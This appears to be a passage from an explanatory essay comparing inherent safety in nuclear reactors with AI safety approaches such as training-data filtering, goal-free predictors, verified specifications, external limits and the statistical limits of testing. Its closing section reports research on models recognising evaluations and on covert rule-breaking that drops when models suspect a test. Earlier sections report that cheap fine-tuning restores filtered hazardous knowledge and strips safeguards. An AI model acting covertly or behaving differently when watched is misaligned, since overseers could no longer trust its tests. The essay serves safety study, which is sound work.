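This matters in an accident because radioactive material that has already left the fuel may escape even if no more particles fail. In the AVR, some of it had stuck to graphite dust, which a sudden loss of pressure could carry away. Moormann estimates that using modern fuel throughout would have cut the strontium contamination by a factor of 10 to 30, and the caesium contamination by less.

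The high temperatures also cast doubt on older safety calculations. Hot graphite reacts with water to make flammable gas, so from 1974 the AVR's licence required its operators to show every year that the gas concentration would stay below 12% in an accident. The expert group could not find out whether those calculations accounted for the temperatures discovered later.

### A passive cooler behind electric valves

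Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers. In each, steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back by gravity. This closely resembles the IAEA's example of a passive system with no moving parts. But according to the American Nuclear Society, a valve normally keeps the return line closed until a high-pressure signal opens it. A condenser that needs this signal belongs in the IAEA's least passive category.

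TEPCO, the plant's operator, reported that after the earthquake on 11 March 2011, the condensers opened automatically at 14:52 and reduced the pressure in the reactor. Operators closed them at about 15:03. The tsunami then flooded the plant's power supplies, including the batteries.

The loss of battery power triggered a signal to close the isolation valves. If a condenser pipe had broken, closing them would have kept radioactive steam from escaping. But the pipes were intact, so closing the valves cut off the cooling. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in this situation.

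The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condensers did not work from then on. Some of the cooling water in one condenser appeared to have boiled away after the tsunami, so TEPCO concluded that its inner valves had not closed fully. TEPCO could not tell how far open they were.

The case shows that a regulator has to trace everything a passive system depends on, including the position its valves take when the power fails. The same requirement applies to the BWRX-300, which also relies on large condensers. Natural circulation worked for about ten minutes before anyone closed the valves, so the case does not discredit it. Open valves might not have saved the reactor, though, because the tanks held only enough water for about eight hours.

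### Passive systems that fall short with nothing broken

A passive system can also fail with every pipe intact and every valve in the right position, because the forces that drive it are small. Reliability engineers call this functional failure.

In natural circulation, the driving pressure is the difference in density between the hot and cold coolant, multiplied by gravity and by the height of the loop. Suppose the densities differ by 50 kilograms per cubic metre and the loop is 5 metres high. The driving pressure is

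50 × 9.8 × 5 ≈ 2,450 pascals

This is about 2.4% of atmospheric pressure, and a pump can easily provide a hundred times as much. A pocket of trapped gas or deposits in a pipe might barely affect a pumped system but seriously weaken this one.

Natural circulation can partly correct itself, though. If the flow slows, the coolant picks up more heat, which increases the difference in density and so the driving pressure. Under the common simplifying assumptions that the heating rate is fixed and friction rises with the square of the flow, doubling the pipe's resistance reduces the flow by only about 21% and increases the coolant's temperature rise by about 26%. If the design can tolerate a 50% larger temperature rise, the resistance could reach about 3.4 times its original value before exceeding that limit. But a gas pocket that completely blocks the loop would stop the flow regardless of this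 margin.

Analysts estimate how likely a functional failure is by running a computer model many times with different inputs and counting the runs that exceed a limit. *An Integrated Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in High Temperature Gas Cooled Reactors* (2024) reports 200 such runs for the German design on which the HTR-PM is based. They simulate a loss of helium flow while the reactor stays under pressure. The hottest fuel in any run reached 1,105°C, about 500 degrees below the limit.

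If the 200 runs were independent random samples, an analyst could be about 95% confident that at least 98.5% of the model's possible results lie below that maximum, because 0.985 to the 200th power is about 0.05. The 500-degree margin is more reassuring than the number of runs. But every run uses the same model, so if the model leaves out whatever made the AVR so hot, more runs would not reveal it.

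### Seven conditions

These cases suggest seven conditions for relying on an inherent feature. The list is a synthesis of the evidence, and no regulator has adopted it as a standard.

1. The developer names the hazard. For the HTR-PM, this might be fuel overheating after a loss of cooling. Water and air entering the core are separate hazards, as GRS points out, and need their own evidence.
2. Quantity or physics caps the worst case. The cap might come from a small stock of fission products, or from a core narrow enough to lose its heat. A low estimated probability is not a cap.
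3. The mechanism needs no signal, outside power or person. Expansion in EBR-II's core meets this condition. The isolation condensers at Fukushima did not, because their valves depended on electrical signals.
4. Engineers have tested the mechanism under the failure in question. EBR-II's operators actually switched off the pumps at full power. The HTR-PM tests cover a loss of cooling, but not a loss of helium or a failure of the shutdown rods. For a cap based only on quantity, measuring the stock can take the place of this test.
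5. The developer states the limits within which the evidence holds, and later changes stay inside them. Relevant limits include power, core size, burn-up and operating temperature. Someone also has to check that the plant really operates within them, which the AVR's operators could not do for most of its life.
6. The developer counts new and transferred hazards. Graphite helps a pebble-bed core survive without cooling, but it can burn and produces dust. EBR-II's sodium works at low pressure but burns in air.
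7. The remaining possible gain is smaller than the cost of the cheapest improvement. This is the cost test that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies to design alternatives, with a margin for errors in the accident frequency.

The first six conditions concern whether the safety claim is true and complete, and the seventh concerns whether it is worth looking for something better. A reactor's design could limit how severe its worst accident can be, and the reactor could still benefit from a cheap valve.

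The sixth and seventh conditions involve some comparison, as critics of exemptions say, but that comparison can be far smaller than a review of every feasible reactor.

### What a design earns by meeting them

A design that meets all seven conditions needs no further comparison for the named hazard. It may still need one for other hazards, or because the law requires one for reasons such as land use.

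The very small reactor in the earlier cost example, whose worst accident could cost no more than $50 million, might qualify. Its developer would have to show that the reactor meets the other conditions and that such an accident is much rarer than once in 1,400 years, the frequency at which a $500,000 improvement would pay for itself.

If the owner later doubles the reactor's power, the worst case might double to $100 million. The improvement would then pay for itself if such an accident happened about once every 2,800 years. The exemption might still apply, but the owner would have to show again that it does.

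A design that meets only some of the conditions earns a narrower comparison, which depends on what is missing.

| Condition not met | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|
| Hazard named, or worst case capped | A full comparison of whole designs and added features |
| No signal, power or person | Other ways to start and sustain the mechanism, such as valves that open when power fails |
| Tested under the failure | The design with and without a backup that does not rely on the untested feature |
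| Limits stated and kept | The design as its owner will run it, against a smaller, cooler or less powerful version |
| New and transferred hazards counted | Other designs, judged on the hazards left out |
| Remaining gain below the cheapest improvement | Added features whose cost might be justified |

The hazard and the cap come first because the other conditions depend on them. For example, a test cannot support a cap that nobody has defined. If a developer calls a design "inherently safe" but meets none of the conditions, the design still needs a full comparison with alternative designs.

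The HTR-PM would fall somewhere in the middle. Its developers have good evidence that it can survive a loss of cooling from 200 megawatts when the shutdown rods drop, so a regulator need not ask them to compare emergency pumps for that event. At 250 megawatts, they would have to show that the margin is large enough or compare the reactor with one limited to lower power. They would also have to compare ways of keeping water out of the core. They have already put the steam generator lower than the reactor, which makes water less likely to enter the core than in the AVR, where the steam generator sat above it.

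#### Testing a reactor that nobody has built

Developers could object that the fourth condition is impossible to meet in time. A regulator decides before construction whether to require a comparison of alternative designs, but engineers can test a complete reactor only after it is built. The HTR-PM took about eleven years to build. If it had failed its cooling tests, switching to a different type of reactor would no longer have been realistic.

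Planchon and colleagues report that before the full tests at EBR-II, engineers changed the coolant flow by up to 30% and measured how the power responded. These mild tests reliably predicted what happened when the pumps stopped. Operators of a new reactor could likewise begin with small disturbances at low power and continue only while the results matched the predictions, which would make testing safer but still require a reactor.

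For a new design, a regulator could accept tests of an earlier reactor with the same fuel and a similar size, power density and operating temperature. If no such reactor exists, the developer should compare alternatives before building its first reactor. Later copies could rely on that reactor's test results if they stayed within the same limits. A reactor whose safety depends only on a very small stock of radioactive material could qualify from the start, because engineers can calculate the stock in advance and check it as the reactor runs.

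## The case that an AI system can be made inherently safe

Engineers can put an upper limit on the harm a reactor accident could cause because they can measure how much radioactive material the reactor holds. Making the same argument about an AI system requires identifying the hazard first. Researchers have named several, including misleading patterns in training data, knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and goals that a system might pursue against its operators' wishes. For each of these, they have proposed a way to build a system without it. Others accept whatever training produces and use external controls to limit what the system can do.

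### Leaving out misleading patterns

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) set out what inherently safe design could mean for a model trained on data. His engineering example is filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen, which removes the fire hazard.

A trained model makes predictions from patterns in past data. Some of those patterns are quirks of when or how the data was collected, and they may not hold once the model is in use. Varshney suggests two ways to keep these quirks out of the model. Designers can insist on a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, so that someone can notice and remove quirks. They can also drop any input that does not help cause the outcome.

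Varshney and Alemzadeh rule out the popular shortcut of training a complex model and explaining its decisions afterwards. The explanation is not the rule the model uses, so it cannot guarantee that the model is free of the quirk.

In one reported case, a team at IBM built a model to predict which employees would resign within six months, and insisted that its rules be readable. When the team read the rules, it found that some depended on contracts that required employees of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. Few of those employees left during that period, but the pattern would end when the contracts expired.

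Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, 1,000 of whom joined when it acquired another company. While their contracts hold, 1% of them resign in six months, compared with 10% of everyone else. After the contracts expire, 15% of them resign. One model takes an employee's former company as an input and another ignores it. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

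| | While the contracts hold | After they expire |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired employees who resign | 10 | 150 |
| Prediction using the former company | 10 | 10 |
| Prediction ignoring the former company | 91 | 91 |
| Error across the firm, using it | 0.0820 | 0.0957 |
| Error across the firm, ignoring it | 0.0827 | 0.0942 |

The model with the misleading input is slightly more accurate on the old data, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would keep it. After the contracts expire, it predicts that 10 of these employees will resign, but 150 leave. The other model's prediction is also far off, but by less.

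Readable rules help a person find a hazard but do not remove it, so the method depends on someone recognising the quirk. Deleting an input can also fail if other inputs carry the same information. In a loan-approval model for rural India, the applicant's surname improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points, but it also indicated religion and caste. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that dropping the surname would not ensure fairness, because other inputs may be correlated with it.

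This kind of design therefore removes a pattern only if someone has found it and cleared it from all the inputs. It makes harm from unnoticed patterns less likely. Varshney expects only that readable, causal models will reduce uncertainty, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

The approach has lasted best for decisions based on a table of facts about a person, such as lending or parole. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. But the most capable systems, such as large language models, have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read them as rules. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US research workshop, says that the workings of today's complex models are opaque to their users and that their predictions come without safety guarantees.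 The participants still shared Varshney's concern, and some would call a model unsafe if it gave correct answers for the wrong reasons.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers of a language model cannot inspect every pattern it learns, but they choose the text it learns from. If they remove all the text about a dangerous subject, the model may never learn it. This resembles Kletz's advice to ask whether a chemical plant needs to keep dangerous materials at all.

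Inherent safety matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Developers cannot recall a published model, and someone with a copy can fine-tune it, which means training it further on text they choose. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are often enough to undo safeguards that the developer added after the main training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering would last longer. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter worked in stages:

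1. They used another language model to draw up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could help or harm people.
2. They scanned the training documents for these terms. About 92% of the documents had too few to need further attention.
3. In the stricter version, they deleted all the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training, and the harmless ones stayed in.

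The full filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. The stricter version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last phase.

The researchers measured the result with biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

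The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly defeated the other safeguards.

But a model can use information it has never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Any model with a search tool is in the same situation. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes text on a chosen subject, made it harder for models to use the passage. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

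#### How much the filter is worth

Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Document filtering was less effective, with a figure of about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no measurable effect on its knowledge of more distant subjects.

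Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models that work with protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Larger models are usually better at predicting the effects of mutations, but with this filtering, increasing the size brought only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins.

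The same researchers then fine-tuned the models on the data they had withheld. Even at the largest size, less than $80 of computing restored almost all the lost performance. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. They conclude that filtering "does not by itself constitute a robust safeguard".

This is consistent with what O'Brien and colleagues measured. Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with a few hundred, but it costs little, and they say it is not very much in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data, since the biology dataset and tests they used were part of a set that cost more than $200,000 to make. Good data may be hard to find for some subjects, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

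Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it, so they question how much the filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved.

Developers can make the removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during training. For a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring that knowledge would take over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. If the $100 estimate rose by the same factor, which nobody has shown, restoration would cost about $2,000. That might deter a casual user but is unlikely to deter a well-funded group.

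Another approach keeps the ability but isolates it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes models of up to 5 billion parameters in which separate parts hold potentially harmful abilities. A developer can leave out those parts for most users, and the models without them closely match ones trained on filtered data. A hospital could then use a model with more biological knowledge than the public version. The developer would still have the dangerous part, just as a company that moved its chlorine to a guarded building would still have the chlorine.

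Filtering works only if someone can separate the hazardous material from the rest. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises two questions about this approach. The first is what to do when harmful and useful skills overlap, as they do in attacking and defending computer networks. The second is whether a dangerous ability could emerge from text that passed a filter. There is some reason to worry that it could, because Rathi and Radford recount that users could get basic French out of GPT-2, an early language model, even though its English training documents contained only scraps of French.

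Filtering the training data removes one hazard, the model's own knowledge of a chosen subject, as far as tests can detect. It only makes misuse less likely, because a person can still fine-tune the model or supply the missing documents. A company that keeps its model's parameters private can prevent the fine-tuning, which makes the filter more dependable. O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering as one layer of defence among several. They also suspect that it works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

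### Building a system without goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI system could know a great deal and still be safe if it had no reason to misuse its knowledge. They want to remove the hazard of agency, the pursuit of goals by acting on the world, and propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts instead. People could use it for research, as a check on AI agents, or to design safer AI.

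*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the design in more detail. Developers would first put each piece of data in context. For example, a claim on a website would count as evidence that someone made the claim, which is weaker than evidence that the claim is true. They would then train a Predictor to estimate the probability of any statement in a given context. The target is the probability that follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

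The Predictor could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. If z stands for an explanation and X for the statement in question, the two methods should agree:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close tomorrow. The Predictor puts the chance of a flood at 20%, the chance of closure in a flood at 90%, and the chance of closure otherwise at 5%. The average is

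0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

If an AI system's direct answer is 35% but its answers to the parts of the question imply a different figure, at least one of its estimates must be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that training would penalise such disagreements, and that without this consistency the answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. Existing language models cannot be assumed to have this consistency, since earlier researchers found that they break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

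Consistency helps with accuracy, but the safety argument is about how forecasts influence events. A forecast that a bank will collapse can cause the collapse by frightening customers into withdrawing their money. If developers reward a system whenever its published forecasts turn out right, they may train it to make self-fulfilling ones. The Predictor is supposed to be "honest" in the technical sense that its answers depend on its data and starting assumptions, and never on the effects the answers would have.

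*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which proposes a complementary method, describes how the developers would try to make the system inherently safe. During training, the Predictor treats its own published answer as set from outside, not as evidence about the world. Nothing that happens after an answer is released is used as a training signal. A separate component, the Scaffold, decides which answers to release, using criteria that people write in advance and can audit.

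If all this works, the design removes one source of the hazard, because training never rewards the model for influencing events. It only makes other sources less likely. The 2025 proposal describes reducing the risk that agency will emerge, not ruling it out. The model could still give wrong answers, and a person with bad intentions could ask it for answers that help them do harm.

The hazard can also return when someone connects the Predictor to an agent. Suppose it serves as a guardrail, which is only an active safeguard, and blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. An agent that took a million actions, all just under the limit, could still cause harm about 100 times, even if every estimate were right.

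The proponents claim that a Predictor of this kind would be accurate and safe, and call their arguments "semi-formal". No test of a full-scale Scientist AI appears to have been published, so the case for it still rests mainly on theory.

### Proving that outputs stay within a specification

Mathematical proof would give a firmer guarantee than training can. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the outputs satisfy the specification according to the world model.

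Take an invented example of a warehouse vehicle steered by a learned model. The specification is that it must never hit a person while it is moving. The world model contains these assumptions:

- The vehicle travels at up to 2 metres per second.
- It takes 0.2 seconds to react, then slows by at least 3 metres per second every second.
- People walk towards it at up to 1.6 metres per second.

The vehicle travels 0.4 metres while reacting and about 0.67 metres while braking. In those 0.87 seconds, a person could walk about 1.39 metres. The total is 2.46 metres, so a simple program that starts braking whenever someone comes within 2.5 metres would satisfy the specification. The proof does not depend on the learned model's output, because the program can override it.

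The obvious objection is that the world model may be wrong. On a wet floor, the vehicle might slow by only 1 metre per second every second. It would need 2.4 metres to stop, and a person could walk 3.5 metres while it stopped, so the safe distance would be 5.9 metres. The proof for 2.5 metres would still be mathematically valid, but the vehicle could hit someone.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to be complete or exact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, including unlikely ones, and include uncertainty about its assumptions. People can inspect it, unlike the inside of a large neural network. The system can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simpler, safer mode when they differ.

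This is a good answer for the warehouse. Engineers could assume the worst floor and require 6 metres, though the vehicle would then keep stopping in a busy aisle. A monitor could also detect that the wheels were slipping. The answer is weaker when nobody knows which assumptions matter, or when the monitor cannot tell what is happening. *Science of Safe AI* lists the second problem as a basic limit of monitoring, because there is often no correct answer to check a system's output against while it is in use.

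Writing the specification can be just as hard. The workshop's participants contrasted a rule that a car must never exceed the speed limit with the wish that "bad things do not happen". An engineer can express the speed rule mathematically, but not the wish. *Science of Safe AI* also notes that formal verification becomes very difficult as systems grow and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. In the warehouse, the proof depends on the sensors detecting people. If a learned vision system detects them, someone has to prove that it recognises a person carrying a large box, and no simple formula defines what such a person looks like.

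A sound proof rules out every output that would break the specification in the world model. In the real world, it makes harm less likely to the extent that the model is accurate. Proponents claim that this approach can provide high-assurance, quantitative guarantees, which testing alone cannot. These guarantees are more like an engineer's calculation than like removing a hazard, as when an airship is built without hydrogen. They are most convincing for narrow tasks with measurable quantities.

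### Limits outside the model

An engineer can sometimes argue that a system is safe without making any claim about the model, by restricting the equipment or accounts the model controls. These external limits come closest to meeting the conditions for relying on an inherent feature in a reactor, because the worst case can depend only on quantities that anyone can check.

A robot arm can be too weak to cause a serious injury. The energy of a moving arm is

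E = ½mv²

where m is the mass in motion and v is its speed. If 2 kilograms can move at no more than 0.25 metres per second, the energy is about 0.06 joules, roughly that of an egg that has fallen 10 centimetres. No output from the learned component can change this if the motor and gears physically cannot go faster. If another program enforces the speed limit, the guarantee is only as good as that program. The calculation also covers only one hazard. Even a slow arm could crush a finger if it pushed hard enough, and it could cut someone if it held a knife.

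A drug pump shows why engineers need to cap the right quantity. If the mechanism cannot deliver more than 5 millilitres an hour, a faulty program could still deliver 40 millilitres during an eight-hour night. A reservoir that holds only 10 millilitres would also cap the total, though a nurse would have to refill it more often. Neither limit prevents the program from delivering too little.

Software agents can have similar limits. An agent that books travel does not need a password for the payroll system, and one that pays with a prepaid card holding $500 cannot spend $5,000 on it. Withholding the password removes the agent's authorised access, but the payroll system must still block unauthorised access, and it may have a flaw. An employee may also have left a password in a file that the agent can read, or the agent could ask someone in payroll to make a payroll change. Digital limits are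 usually less certain than the limits set by a small motor or reservoir, but they can still reduce the risk a great deal.

External limits remove the part of a hazard above a cap. Harm below the cap remains possible, and its likelihood still depends on the model. Engineers who favour these limits claim only that the cap holds whatever the model does. That claim is narrower than those made for the other designs and much easier to check.

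#### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

Two radiotherapy machines from the 1980s show how much a limit outside the software can matter. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known overdoses between 1985 and 1987 that killed or seriously injured patients.

The Therac-25 could treat patients directly with electrons, or produce X-rays by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. The strong beam was extremely dangerous without the target in place. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to stop the beam from firing that way. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

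In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software registered only part of the change because she made it while the machine was still setting its magnets. The doctor had prescribed a radiation dose of 180 rads, but the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in a small area and died five months later. The same fault killed another patient at the clinic the following month.

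After learning of the accidents, a physicist at a centre connected with the University of Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students there had been entering and changing settings in unusual ways, and the machine had kept blowing fuses and tripping circuit breakers. No patient received an overdose, because the hardware shut off the beam.

The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but it left out programming errors. The protection from the Therac-20's hardware did not depend on anyone estimating that chance correctly. Programmers wrote this software by hand, but the hardware would have given the same protection if the faulty command had come from a trained model.

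However, the interlocks were not an inherent safety feature. A limit outside the software can still be an active safeguard that might fail. The Therac-20 could still produce the strong beam, and its circuits had to detect the danger and act. A machine that could produce only the weak beam would have removed the hazard, but it could not have given X-ray treatment.

The Therac-20's interlocks also hid the fault. Users treated the blown fuses as a nuisance, so nobody traced the cause until patients had died on the newer machine. An engineer who relies on an external limit therefore needs to record how often it is triggered, especially if someone may later reuse the software without that limit.

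## The case that learned behaviour cannot be inherently safe

An engineer can check whether a reactor will shut itself down by calculating how far its metal will expand as it heats up. Nobody can do a similar calculation to check whether a language model will refuse to help someone build a weapon. Its developers know that it refused in their tests, but no law of nature requires it to refuse the next request. Sceptics conclude that training can make a model well behaved but not inherently safe.

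### Physical law and observed habit

Before they tested the EBR-II reactor's shutdown behaviour at full power, engineers could calculate how much warming would stop the chain reaction. Physics gave them a reason to trust the reactor in conditions they had not yet tested.

Developers of a trained model have much less basis for predicting its behaviour. Although the model processes each input by ordinary arithmetic, not at random, sceptics argue that nobody can work out from its billions of parameters what it will do with an unfamiliar input. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition network that correctly labelled a picture of a school bus, but labelled it an ostrich after a change to the pixels too small for a person to see.

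Ordinary software has a milder form of this weakness. A mechanical part tends to fail under too much weight, heat or other stress, so an engineer can test it at twice the normal load and trust it at the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually has no equivalent of load. It fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought to try.

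*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) says that reactor accidents also follow a limited number of patterns, whereas AI systems can fail in many more ways. That makes it harder to estimate how likely an AI system's safeguards are to fail. *GURU* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, which suggests it shares some of this caution.

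Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its errors or increase its rewards over many examples. This can make a bad output rarer, but Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that it cannot guarantee the output will never occur. Training lowers the probabilities in the formula for risk but does not reduce the largest harm.

The argument applies only to learned models that are too large to check. Suppose a trained heating controller can choose only 18, 20 or 22°C. An engineer can examine all three settings and ignore how the model chooses between them. But that limit comes from the list the designers wrote, not from the model's training.

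### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, argues more broadly that safety is a property of a whole system in use, including its operators and the organisation that runs it. Dobbe applies her lessons to AI, including the lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, guidance software that had worked well in the Ariane 4 rocket led to the loss of the first Ariane 5, which flew differently.

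Dobbe describes a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on "Autopilot" drove into a lorry crossing the highway. US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry in that position, and that the car let its driver stop paying attention for long periods. A better vision system might have prevented the crash, and so might a car that could not continue without an attentive driver. An inspector who examined only the vision model would have missed the second remedy.

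Under this argument, some safety claims about a single part can still hold. A site without chlorine cannot leak chlorine, whoever runs it. But a model's instructions cannot be judged safe without knowing where they will be used. An instruction to open a valve, for example, is safe or dangerous depending on what is in the pipe. A developer who certifies a general-purpose model cannot know what systems its customers will connect it to.

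Dobbe applies Leveson's view by recommending that engineers identify the states a system must never enter, then design constraints that keep it out of them. Some of these constraints can be physical, so his argument against relying on the model supports external limits.

### What clean tests can establish

If physics cannot supply a guarantee, a developer might hope to replace it with a very large number of tests. Statisticians can calculate how much those tests show. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is

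(1 − p)ⁿ

If this chance is below 5% for a given value of p, a clean record would be surprising, so an analyst can reject that value with 95% confidence. The largest value the analyst cannot reject is about 3 ÷ n. After 30,000 clean trials, for instance, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 10,000.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
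| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

These are upper limits, and the model may be much better. The tests just cannot show that it is.

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because regulators wanted flight software to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA's Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and even with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

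Littlewood and Strigini put the same difficulty another way. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and an observer has no other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 50%. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will last 9,000 more is 10%. An observer can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program will run for a million hours only if they more or less believed it before the test.

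Physics can justify such a prior belief for a reactor, but a developer's good record justifies only a weaker one about its next model. If a company's last eight models all met a standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 9 in 10 chance that the ninth will meet it. The formula treats the models as similar, which is generous when each one is larger than the last and trained on different data.

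Fixing faults does not remove the problem either. Testers tend to find the common faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. In data from some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling this out by testing requires another long run of the program. Retraining a model can change its answers on subjects unrelated to the repair, so its earlier clean record is even less useful than a repaired program's.

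#### More copies and more tests

Every copy of a model has the same faults, so running many copies spreads the risk less than running many pumps, which often wear out at different times. *GURU* reports that shared software faults are the main concern about common-cause failures in nuclear plants' digital controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

Checking one model with a second of a different design helps less than one might expect, because some cases are hard for every model. Suppose each model misses 1 dangerous case in 10,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same case once in 100 million. But if half of each model's mistakes fall on the same hard cases, both will miss about 1 in 20,000, which is 5,000 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail together.

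A better reply from supporters of testing is that a language model, unlike an aircraft, can face millions of trials in parallel, so the tests in the bottom rows of the table may be feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible and say that they never proposed a fixed limit on what tests can show. They add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the marking program is reliable. If that program catches only half of a model's failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures still allow a failure rate of 2 in 10,000. For open-ended advice, people may not agree on what counts as a failure.

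#### Tests that differ from real use

All these figures assume that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose 1% of the questions a medical model receives are about doses for infants. A fair sample of 30,000 questions would contain about 300 of them, but the developers include only 30. The model answers all 30,000 questions correctly.

Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 9.5%. If people ask a million questions a day and 10,000 of them concern infants, the model could give about 950 wrong doses a day, far more than the 100 failures that the headline figure allows. If the tests contained no questions about infants, the results would set no limit on the failure rate for that group.

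A careful developer could fix this gap. The National Academies' committee worries about unknown gaps, because teams often train models on data collected for another purpose, which makes it hard to define which situations the data cover. Models also have difficulty detecting inputs unlike anything in their training data.

According to the committee, a 5% error rate is excellent on a standard image test, but some critical systems require failure rates below 1 in a billion. These rates are only roughly comparable, since a misread image does not always cause an accident. But the gap is so wide that the committee considers it essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

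### Models that recognise a test

A bridge carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching, but a language model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Tests often differ from ordinary requests in ways that the model can detect.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

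There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Making them more aware of this reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. The training may still have helped a great deal, but the 0.4% probably understates how often the model would act covertly if it never suspected a test.

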